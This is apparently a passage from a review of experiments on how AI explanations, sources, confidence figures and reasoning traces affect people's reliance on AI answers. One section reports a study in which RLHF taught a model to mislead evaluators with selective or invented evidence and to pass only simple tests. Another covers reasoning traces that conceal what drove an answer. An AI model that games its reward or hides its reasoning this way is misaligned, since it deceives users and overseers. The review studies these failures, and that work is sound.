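In the second experiment, 100 people, split into five groups of 20, each attempted ten difficult puzzles. One group worked alone and got 24.6% right. The other four groups saw the AI's answers, which were right on six of the ten puzzles. One of these groups saw only the answers, and the other three also saw either a rationale, a heatmap or a probability for each option. The four groups' accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 60.5%, and none did significantly better than another.

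The third experiment gave ten logic questions to 80 people, again in groups of 20. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and six were right. One group saw only the answer, and the other three also saw either ChatGPT-5's rationale, an expert's rationale, or ChatGPT-5's probabilities. The table gives the main results. The 57% is calculated from the two figures beside it.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement when the AI was right | Error recovery when it was wrong | Final accuracy |
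|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Model's rationale | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57% |
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions | Model's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions | Expert's rationale | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic questions | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people who saw probabilities recovered from 30 errors and people who saw rationales recovered from 13, out of only 80 decisions about wrong answers in each group. A test across all four groups that had an AI gave p = .055, just above the usual .05 threshold for significance. The rationale group also saw Claude's answers while the probability group saw DCNet's, and the researchers selected the puzzles for each group to get six right answers and four wrong ones. The groups therefore faced different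 mistakes, and Claude's may have been harder to spot.

The researchers calculated that accuracy on the puzzles would have been 69.5%, the highest score, if a computer had used DCNet's answer whenever its top choice was more than ten percentage points ahead of its second, and the person's answer otherwise. The same 20 people scored 60.5% when they decided every case themselves. Nobody has tried this rule on a new group, but the result suggests that the best use of a probability may sometimes be to decide which cases a person needs to see.

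On the logic questions, people who saw the model's rationales did significantly better than every other group. They also beat the AI, which was right 60% of the time, so they can't have just accepted all its answers. But they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. The correction figures are less certain than the accuracy figures, because Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for both, and one may be a copying error.

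An earlier version of the paper, *The Persuasion Paradox*, reported the same success with logic questions but concluded that rationales can increase people's confidence and reliance without improving their performance, and sometimes while making it worse. The revision drops this general claim and concludes that the form of help should suit the task. This is fairer, because rationales produced a large gain on one of the two tasks.

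It is harder to say why the tasks differed. The earlier version suggests that people had to translate a verbal rationale back into shapes and positions, whereas a logic question is already in words. This fits the maze studies, in which written directions were no better than no explanation. But many other things changed between the two tasks:

- ChatGPT-5 is a newer model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and may write better rationales.
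- The researchers asked Claude for three or four lines on the best choice, but asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on every option. If readers saw all of this, they could compare the options, much as Fok and Weld's imagined readers could compare routes to all three exits.
- The logic questions had four options instead of eight, so someone who rejected a wrong answer had a better chance of hitting on the right one.
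- ChatGPT-5 often gave its choice a very high probability whether or not it was right, so its probabilities were a poor guide. DCNet's matched its accuracy more closely.

The comparison with the expert's rationales is cleaner because the answers came from ChatGPT-5 in both groups. Those rationales came from Bansal's experiment, where they helped people no more than a confidence figure did. Cohen's result suggests that a different kind of rationale can do better on the same kind of question, which doesn't really contradict Bansal's finding. Cohen's experiment needs repeating, though, because it used only ten questions, four of which the AI answered wrongly.

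### Trust and responsibility

Explanations may also affect how people see their own part in the decision. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. About half of them also saw feature weights. The AI was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs so that it was right only half the time.

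They counted harmful switches, in which a person gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. These happened about once per person. They also asked people afterwards how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. They then estimated how these measures were linked. The figures below show how much the number of harmful switches rises, in standard deviations, when perceived clarity rises by one standard deviation.

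| Link between clarity and harmful switches | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | +0.211 |
| Through the AI's responsibility | 0.664 × 0.327 | +0.217 |
| Total | −0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 | +0.173 |

Among people with the same trust in the AI and the same view of who was responsible, those who found the AI clearer made fewer harmful switches. But people who found it clearer also tended to see it as more competent and more responsible, and both views were associated with more harmful switches. Together, these two associations outweighed the benefit. The link with responsibility fits the cost-benefit model well, since someone who sees the decision as the AI's has less to gain by checking it.

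The study is weak evidence that explanations do harm. The researchers assigned only the explanations at random. People also answered the questionnaire after the task, so those who had followed the AI may have rated it more highly to justify their choices. Explanations raised perceived clarity by only 0.192, and multiplying this by the total of 0.173 gives an effect on harmful switches of about 0.03. The plain correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, which could easily be chance with 200 people.

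The total link between clarity and helpful switches, from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, was 0.174, nearly the same as for harmful switches. This looks more like a general readiness to follow the AI than a particular tendency to follow its mistakes, although Matschak and colleagues emphasise that the links through trust and responsibility were significant only for harmful switches.

### A procedure for deciding

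A designer can start by checking whether readers could use the explanation to catch a mistake. One way is to collect some of the AI's wrong answers, with their explanations, and look for anything that would reveal the mistake to someone with the readers' knowledge. If there is nothing, it is usually better to leave the explanation off the decision screen and show a confidence figure that tracks the AI's accuracy, if one is available. Developers and auditors may still want the explanation to find faults in the model.

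If readers could catch mistakes, the designer should time them checking some answers and doing the same task alone. If checking takes about as long as doing the task, many people will do neither and just accept the answer. Changing the form of the explanation may help, as highlighting the route did in the mazes. If it doesn't, the explanation is probably not worth showing unless the stakes are high enough to make people work through it.

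The last step is to compare the cost of checking with the cost of the mistakes it would prevent. Suppose a bank's AI gets one loan application in 20 wrong because of mistyped figures. Its explanation lists the figures it relied on, and a loan officer can catch half of these mistakes by comparing them with the original documents. If each mistake costs the bank £2,000, checking saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × £2,000 = £50 per application, which easily justifies five minutes of the officer's time. If the AI got only one application in 2,000 wrong, checking would save an average of 50p and wouldn't be worth it. The designer should also subtract from this saving the cost of any wrong answers that the explanation makes more convincing.

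This calculation is from the bank's point of view. The officer spends the five minutes but doesn't lose the £2,000, and if the bank pays per application processed, checking costs the officer money. In that case, even an explanation that is easy to check will do little good unless the bank also gives the officer time to use it and a reason to care about the result.

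## Writing a rationale: tone, sources and visible flaws

A designer who shows a written rationale can usually instruct the model to use a plain or persuasive tone, cite sources, and either keep each claim separate or blend them all into a smooth paragraph. The evidence suggests that tone matters less than whether readers can see what the answer depends on.

### Tone

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether more persuasive rationales change people's decisions. They recruited 320 people online, who each made 20 predictions about strangers from a short table of facts. Half the participants judged whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and the other half judged whether a school student had passed a course. GPT-4o also made a prediction for each case and was right about 70% of the time. One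 group saw only its prediction. The other three groups also saw a rationale, which was neutral for one group, mildly persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third. The three versions were of similar length, which matters because length alone can affect trust.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had predicted before collecting the data that persuasion would reduce accuracy and increase reliance. People who saw the neutral rationale followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction. The mildly persuasive rationale had a similar but less certain effect, and the extremely persuasive one did not raise reliance any further. The rationales made no clear difference to how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

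The other results are exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to those analyses in advance:

- Much of the extra reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong.
- People who saw the extremely persuasive rationale took longer to decide, even though the clock started only when the whole text had appeared.
- About 30% of people who saw the prediction alone or the neutral rationale did better than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw a persuasive rationale. This difference was not significant.

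The first of these would be the most worrying if it were real, but the accuracy result can't show whether it is. If an AI is right 70% of the time, and people accepted five percentage points more of both its right and its wrong answers, their accuracy would rise by only 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

So there is no good reason to ask a model for a persuasive tone, but a neutral tone doesn't protect readers from wrong answers either. People may have been reacting to the exaggerated and manipulative language in the extreme version, and subtler persuasion might work better. The task also gave readers little to check, since a paragraph about a student's absences and study time can't show whether the student passed.

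### Sources people can open

Kim and colleagues directly compared explanations and sources. Each participant answered eight questions with help from an AI, which was right on four of them. Each of the AI's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions | d' |
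|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 0.10 |

Two of the d' values are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the AI's wrong answers seemed more plausible than its right ones. Explanations made people accept more answers of both kinds, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But when people saw both an explanation and sources, they accepted nearly as many wrong answers as they did with neither.

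Showing both a rationale and sources can lead to more correct decisions than showing sources alone. People accepted 6.5 percentage points more of the right answers when they had both, but also 8.7 points more of the wrong ones. If those rates held with a better AI, showing both would produce more correct decisions whenever the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, 74% of decisions would be correct with both and 69% with sources alone. Even then, sources alone would be better if accepting a wrong answer did more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

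Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source link, while 45 clicked on at least one every time they could. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Those who clicked still ended up with the wrong answer 63% of the time, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

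Links can also make an answer look better even if nobody reads them. Several participants wrote that sources made the AI more credible. When there was no explanation, adding links to a wrong answer raised people's confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Real products sometimes cite pages that don't support the answer or don't exist. Kim and colleagues didn't test such sources, but suspect they could do harm by making an answer look trustworthy.

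### Putting the evidence beside the answer

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the sources easier to reach. They asked 208 people to act as fact-checkers on eight claims. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict, a percentage for how certain it was, and two documents that people could open without leaving the page. One group also got a rationale for the verdict, another got an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the third got only a sentence restating the verdict and percentage. People then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

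This time, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. They said they had based their decision on the documents about 68% of the time. People in the group with rationales for the verdict said they had used the documents 71% of the time and the rationale 61% of the time. Having the documents on the page probably helped, but people may also check more carefully when their job is fact-checking, which was another difference from Kim's experiment.

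| Shown with the verdict and documents | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
| Rationale for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

The d' values, calculated from the group averages, are almost the same, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdict. Warren and colleagues conclude that written explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people can see the evidence. This is encouraging, but with about 70 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. Everyone had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much having them helped.

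The task also favoured caution. In early trials, people read the documents and largely ignored the AI. To draw attention back to it, the researchers added a five-minute limit and asked people to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, instead of between "true" and "false". Someone who chose more research had avoided a wrong verdict but hadn't necessarily found the right one.

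Explanations reduced reading. Without one, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 57% of those who saw a rationale for the verdict and 55% of those who saw an explanation of the certainty. This saves time if the explanation describes the documents accurately, but if it leaves out an inconvenient passage, fewer people will notice.

One claim was that a windmill "could spin until it falls apart" without repaying the energy used to build it. The rationale for the AI's verdict of "false" quoted the longer passage behind the claim, so a reader can compare the two. The passage said that a badly placed windmill may never repay that energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. The explanation of the AI's certainty was flawed because it cited a headline as evidence against the claim and then a fragment of the same headline as support for it.

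The researchers had removed the names of the sources to stop participants judging by reputation, but participants still tried to guess them from the layout, the style and, above all, the presence of statistics. One took "actual numbers and data" as a sign of a respectable source. Since a model can produce a figure as easily as any other phrase, a rationale should give the source of each figure and link to the sentence that contains it.

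### Contradictions and bad logic

The paragraph about Brazil's population was one of three explanations in Kim's experiment that contradicted themselves. Another said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third said that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, then mentioned echidnas, which also lay eggs.

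People accepted about 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Without any explanation they accepted about 73%, so a contradiction roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation. The model produced the contradictions itself, and there were only three, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

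A contradiction can therefore warn readers that an answer may be wrong, so designers should be careful about editing it out. If a second model polishes the Brazil paragraph by deleting the population figures, the text will read better but the answer will still be wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find contradictions and highlight them for the reader. A system that can do this could also recheck the answer before showing it.

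An explanation without contradictions can still be flawed if its statements are true but don't support its conclusion. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found that people believed false headlines 0.35 points less on a five-point scale when the misleading explanation had this flaw. They found no clear benefit for true headlines that the AI called false. People may more easily spot a bad argument for something they already doubt.

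### When the rationale is misleading

Danry's experiment also measured how much a misleading explanation adds to the effect of a wrong verdict. 589 people each rated how true 20 news headlines were, and could change each rating after seeing an AI's verdict. One group saw only "true" or "false", and the other also saw an explanation. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

| Change in belief, on a scale of 1 to 5 | False headline, AI says it is true | True headline, AI says it is false |
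|---|---|---|
| Effect of the verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of the explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

As with Khanna's medical students, the wrong verdict caused most of the harm and the explanation added to it. People who did well on a short test of reflective thinking were not clearly better protected. People who said they knew more about the subject believed a false headline slightly more when a misleading explanation supported it. The last two results are exploratory.

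Danry and colleagues also report that misleading explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though they hadn't planned this comparison. People's existing beliefs explain the difference more simply than the idea that falsehoods are inherently more persuasive. Someone who already doubts a false headline has little reason to change their rating when an honest explanation confirms the doubt, but has more room to change it when a misleading one contradicts it.

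*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, a 2024 draft of the same work, reports that GPT-3, which is now very old, wrote the explanations. The draft also included trivia questions. In one example, it treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels as deceptive an explanation that the box is bright orange, although flight recorders are orange. The published version uses only the headlines, so its results are safer to rely on.

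Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied trust rather than belief. They gave each of 205 people 40 questions with an AI's answers and explanations. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what their rating depended on. In about 65% of cases, they said it depended on the explanation. In those cases, trust averaged 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

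These two figures understate how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who recognised a mistake would often have given their own knowledge as the reason for their rating, which excludes that rating from the comparison. When people did rely on their own knowledge, their trust was 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. On easy questions overall, it was 4.98 for right answers and 3.69 for wrong ones. On hard questions, where people most needed the rationale as a guide, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, at 4.72 and 4.52.

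Fan and colleagues selected explanations that sounded trustworthy, so their results apply to errors at their most convincing. They had no group that saw answers without explanations, and they recorded ratings rather than decisions. Even so, their results fit Danry's, and neither study gives designers reason to expect readers to catch a wrong answer because its rationale sounds wrong.

### Why training on approval favours convincing text

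A model can learn to write convincing rationales for wrong answers without anyone intending it. Many companies train their models partly on people's judgements of which responses are better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an influential version of this method. People ranked several outputs from a model, and the researchers used the rankings to train the model to produce outputs that people preferred. People preferred the outputs of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger, and the training also made models more truthful.

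People can only reward what they notice. Suppose a model writes 100 wrong answers with obvious mistakes, and raters approve 40. If it learns to make the mistakes harder to see, raters might approve 70. Its score would rise even though all 100 answers were still wrong. Learning the correct answers would also raise the score, but on a hard question that may be more difficult than learning to sound right.

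*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found this happening. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The researchers trained a small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. The reward came from a second model that had learned from ordinary users' preferences between chatbot responses. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them.

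Evaluators approved 9.4 percentage points more of the model's answers after the training, but the model was hardly more accurate. On questions it got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and its arguments were often consistent but untrue.

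The researchers found the same problem with computer programs. Evaluators tended to try only two or three simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded a model for programs that passed the two simplest tests. Approval rose by 14.3 points, while correctness again changed little. If the reward had required passing every available test, the model could not have earned it by passing only the simplest ones.

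The models were small and are now old, and the evaluators might have done better with more time, so the results don't show how often current chatbots mislead people in this way. But the incentive exists wherever people reward answers they can't fully check, and product teams can recreate it without training a model. If a team tries two styles of rationale and keeps the one with more thumbs-up ratings, it may be choosing the one that hides mistakes better. In Kim's experiment, after all, readers rated the explanations of right and wrong answers almost equally. The team would learn more by counting how many wrong answers people accept with each style.

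### Rewriting a wrong rationale

The Brazil answer shows what a designer can change. A paraphrase of it might read:

> Yes, more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Brazil is the continent's largest and most populous country. It has over 213 million people out of a total of around 430 million, which is a significant majority.

The paragraph gives readers enough information to reject the answer, but they have to notice that the two figures matter and then divide them. A better version would separate the claims and state what the answer requires. The sources here are examples of what a designer might use.

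> **Answer:** Yes, more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil.

| What the answer depends on | Figure | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Population of South America | 430 million | United Nations estimate, with a link to the figure |
| Population Brazil would need | More than 287 million | Two thirds of 430 million |
| Population of Brazil | 213 million | Brazil's statistics office, with a link to the figure |

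> **Weak points:** The two estimates may be from different years. Neither source gives Brazil's share directly.

The answer is still wrong, but now the reader only has to compare 213 million with 287 million. The new version leaves out Brazil's size, which is irrelevant, and the phrase "a significant majority", which repeats the conclusion as if it were evidence. It also shows how much the weak points matter, since a difference of a year or two between the estimates could not account for a gap of 74 million people.

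A program could make this comparison too, and should do so before anyone sees the answer. The layout is more useful when a person has to do the last step. For the windmill claim, the table could show the claim next to the full source passage, with enough surrounding text to reveal a selective quotation. The reader would then decide whether the passage supports the claim.

None of these experiments tested this layout. The closest evidence is the small maze study in which highlighting the AI's mistakes helped people catch all of them. The layout can make a bad answer look rigorous if the model invents a figure or cites a page that doesn't contain it. Most readers won't click the link, so software should check that each figure appears on the linked page.

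## Choosing between reasoning traces, summaries and two-sided explanations

A rationale for a wrong answer can read as well as one for a right answer, partly because the model writes it to support a conclusion it has already reached. A designer might try to avoid this by showing the reasoning trace, which the model produces before it answers. Another option is a two-sided explanation, in which a model argues both for and against the answer.

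### What current chatbots show

Most large AI companies don't show users the full trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) advises developers who build on its downloadable models to keep raw traces from users, because the traces may contain harmful content or reveal private instructions. ChatGPT showed a summary instead, after a second model had screened it. Google likewise gives developers summaries of Gemini's reasoning.

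According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw trace. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newest Claude models they have to request it. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes an interface that does return the raw trace.

A summary can leave out information that would help a reader. One trace from DeepSeek's R1 model, for a calculus problem, includes a standard shortcut, then the question "Is that property always valid?" and a proof. The summary includes the shortcut but not the question or the proof. The answer was right, but if it had been wrong, the question might have been a useful clue.

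Some products also show a plan. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* describes a version of ChatGPT that can set out its approach at the start, so the user can redirect it while it works. This is a good way to catch a misunderstood request, but a sensible plan can still lead to a wrong answer.

Traces may also become less informative. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra does more of its reasoning in a dense internal form that people can't read. Neither a trace nor a summary of it would include that reasoning.

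### Whether traces are faithful

Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful trace should mention it.

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023 on models prompted to reason step by step. In one experiment, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). The models became more likely to answer (A) to new questions, but gave other reasons for it in their step-by-step reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a review of such work, reports that accuracy fell by up to 36% as a result.

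Those models are now very old. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested newer models that developers had trained to reason before answering. The rate at which these models mentioned the hints they used was often below 20%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites this result as evidence against taking traces at face value. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a more favourable study, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without such training. That study used only one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer, and one set of multiple-choice questions.

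Hints may make traces look less faithful than they usually are, because a model given the answer doesn't need to work it out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to do well, but also that models can keep producing reasoning long after the answer is settled. A trace therefore probably shows how the model reached its answer better on a hard calculation than on an easy question, but a reader can't easily tell which parts of it affected the answer.

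A visible mistake in a trace may not affect the answer. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 instead of 13, then uses 13 to find the perimeter without mentioning the correction. A reader who spotted the 16 might reject the answer even though it is right.

Readers are also poor at working out which steps in a trace influence others. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) measured this influence by experiment, then asked people which earlier step had influenced a later one. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where people largely agreed, the majority answer was correct only 42% of the time.

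Even if a trace is unfaithful, meaning it doesn't show how the model reached its answer, a reader can still use it to check a calculation or a route through a maze. An unfaithful trace does more harm when it leaves out the reader's own influence on the answer. Suppose a doctor tells a chatbot that she suspects pneumonia, and it agrees because she said so. If the trace discusses only the symptoms, she may mistake the answer for an independent second opinion.

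### An experiment with five formats

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, by Vardhan Palod, Upasana Biswas and Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, compares traces, summaries and two-sided explanations directly. The researchers gave high school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's institutes of technology. Most participants would be able to follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves.

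Each person saw eight problems with R1's answers, four of them right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the rest at random. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people:

- The first group saw only the answer.
- The second also saw a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct, in up to 250 words.
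- The third saw a two-sided explanation, with up to 250 words for the answer and 250 against it.
- The fourth saw a summary of R1's trace, in under 250 words.
- The fifth saw the full trace.

The paper's main measure is false trust, the share of wrong answers among those a person judged right. The last two columns of the table, discrimination (d') and acceptance bias (c), are calculated from the first two and don't appear in the paper.

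| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

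In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full trace told right answers from wrong ones about as well as those who saw the two-sided explanation, and both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that only the two-sided explanation genuinely improved this ability. The summary and two-sided groups both accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation, although the researchers say only the two-sided group did.

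The researchers also report that traces and post-hoc explanations increased false trust, but people who saw only the answer had the highest false trust. They attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, which left them little basis for judging the answer without an explanation.

The two-sided explanation has a narrower advantage. People who saw it were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw only the answer, and they were no more inclined to accept answers in general. People who saw the reasoning trace were just as good at telling right from wrong, but they were more inclined to accept answers overall.

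These differences are too uncertain to support a ranking of the formats. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so its standard error is about five percentage points. The largest gap in d', between the full trace and no explanation, is only about 1.6 times its standard error, and the researchers report no significance tests. The results do give some reason to doubt that traces are uniquely misleading.

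Different models also wrote the different formats. DeepSeek-R1 produced the traces, GPT-4o-mini summarised them, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the post-hoc and two-sided explanations. If the summaries were less useful than the traces, the cause might be summarising in general or only the way GPT-4o-mini did it.

### Formats that people like

After each judgement, Palod and colleagues asked people whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of post-hoc explanations, 72.4% of two-sided explanations, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of full traces. The lowest score was for the full trace, the only one of these that the model produced on the way to its answer, and the highest was for the post-hoc explanation, which a different model wrote afterwards.

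People who found a trace helpful tended to accept the answer whether or not it was right. The published percentages imply the following acceptance rates:

| Format and rating | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, helpful | 89% | 84% |
| Trace, not helpful | 53% | 22% |
| Two-sided, helpful | 73% | 45% |

One interpretation is that a confusing trace makes people suspicious, sometimes with good reason. In this experiment, the AI was wrong in about 56% of the cases where people found the trace unhelpful, compared with 45% of the others. But people rated the explanation after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

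*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found a similar link between agreement and trust in an experiment where researchers planted flaws in a model's reasoning. People's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, even when the reasoning was flawed. They were especially bad at noticing missing steps, perhaps because readers fill such gaps without realising it.

A clearer format might help people find mistakes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested this in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* with 50 people recruited through classes at their university. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. The researchers kept only the problems it solved correctly in every format, then added one mistake to some of the solutions. Each person looked for mistakes in six versions of one problem and rated, on other problems, how much they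 would rely on each format.

| Format | People who preferred it | Correct solutions wrongly flagged | Mistakes located | Willingness to rely on it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Step by step | 11 | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Most common result of five attempts | 0 | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Series of smaller questions | 11 | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
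| General template, then solution | 7 | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

People located only 57.1% of the mistakes in the plan, the most popular format, compared with 95.5% in the plain step-by-step version. This suggests that a plan can look well organised without making mistakes easier to find. The study doesn't show that people prefer plans to plain steps, because the plan's lead in popularity was only two people.

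Lim and colleagues also argue that people misjudged the series of smaller questions. It got the most votes for making mistakes easy to locate, yet people wrongly flagged more correct solutions in this format than in any other. This seems a little harsh on the participants, since they located 90.5% of the mistakes in this format. The false alarms are also very few, as the rates of 20.8% and 7.7% would fit five out of 24 and two out of 26.

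The study has other limitations. For the factual problems, the researchers could add mistakes cleanly to only two of the formats, so the mistakes weren't the same across formats. Seeing each problem in six versions may also have helped people, because a number that differs from the other five stands out. The study measured how well people found mistakes in reasoning, which may not match how often they would accept a wrong answer.

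A raw trace may include false starts and repeated checks that a plain step-by-step solution leaves out. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that reading R1's raw traces took more mental effort than reading summaries or post-hoc explanations. A designer who likes the step-by-step result should therefore ask the model for a short worked solution, with each step on its own line, instead of showing the raw trace.

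### Matching the format to the reader

Before they saw the AI's answer, participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The table shows how often each group then judged the AI's answer correctly.

| Reader's knowledge | Answer only | Post-hoc | Two-sided | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
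| Knew the solution | 80.0% | 76.9% | 61.5% | 79.2% | 63.6% |
| Might solve it with time | 47.4% | 61.0% | 64.0% | 51.8% | 61.7% |
| Couldn't solve it | 46.7% | 51.2% | 56.7% | 57.0% | 58.9% |

People who knew the solution did best with the answer alone or a summary. They had given their own answer first, so they could compare it with the AI's. The figures for this group are probably based on very few judgements (61.5% and 76.9% would fit eight and ten out of 13), but the pattern is plausible. For expert users, a sensible default is to show the answer first and let them open a short summary if they disagree.

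People who might have solved the problem on their own did best with two-sided explanations, and almost as well with full traces and post-hoc explanations. These readers know enough to follow up an objection but may not think of it themselves. They did much worse with summaries, possibly because a summary is a tidy argument with too few steps to check.

People who couldn't solve the problem scored slightly higher with the full trace (58.9%) than with the two-sided explanation (56.7%), and the trace also led to slightly less false trust. This runs against the researchers' claim that two-sided explanations are best for people who aren't confident of solving a problem themselves, though the difference is too small to matter much. Guessing would have scored 50%, so a better choice of format won't do much for these readers. They probably need a source they can check or advice from someone who knows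 the subject.

### The costs of a two-sided explanation

A two-sided explanation takes longer to read than a one-sided one. In this experiment, the word limit was 500 for two-sided explanations and 250 for one-sided ones, which means up to an extra minute per answer at 250 words a minute. Nobody reported how long people spent reading. The full trace can be even longer, so reading the two-sided explanation instead may save time.

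The two-sided explanation also leads people to reject some right answers that they would have accepted with a one-sided explanation. People accepted 6.3 percentage points fewer of the right answers and 11.1 points fewer of the wrong ones than they did with the post-hoc explanation. If those differences held for other AIs, the two-sided explanation would produce more correct judgements than the post-hoc one only when the AI was right less than about 64% of the time.

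If the AI is right 90% of the time, the two-sided explanation would make people reject about 57 more right answers and accept about 11 fewer wrong ones per 1,000 answers. This is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than about five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may well be true of a drug dose but probably not of a restaurant recommendation. For the two-sided explanation to be a better choice than the full trace, accepting a wrong answer would have to do more than about nine times as much harm. A designer could reduce the number of right answers people reject by showing the case against only when a user seems too trusting.

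How the model argues against an answer probably matters too. For the calculus problem, V3 wrote that the shortcut "might be misapplied" and that someone could make a mistake in the integration, but R1 had made neither error. These objections apply to almost any calculation, so they give a reader no reason to doubt this answer in particular. For the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, a useful objection would be that Brazil's 213 million people are only about half of South America's 430 million.

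Designers could therefore tell the model to name the step most likely to be wrong and explain how to check it. They could also let it report that it found no specific fault, so that it doesn't have to invent one when the answer is right. Neither instruction was part of this experiment, and the second is risky because readers may take "no fault found" as a reason to stop checking.

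## Displaying confidence in numbers and words

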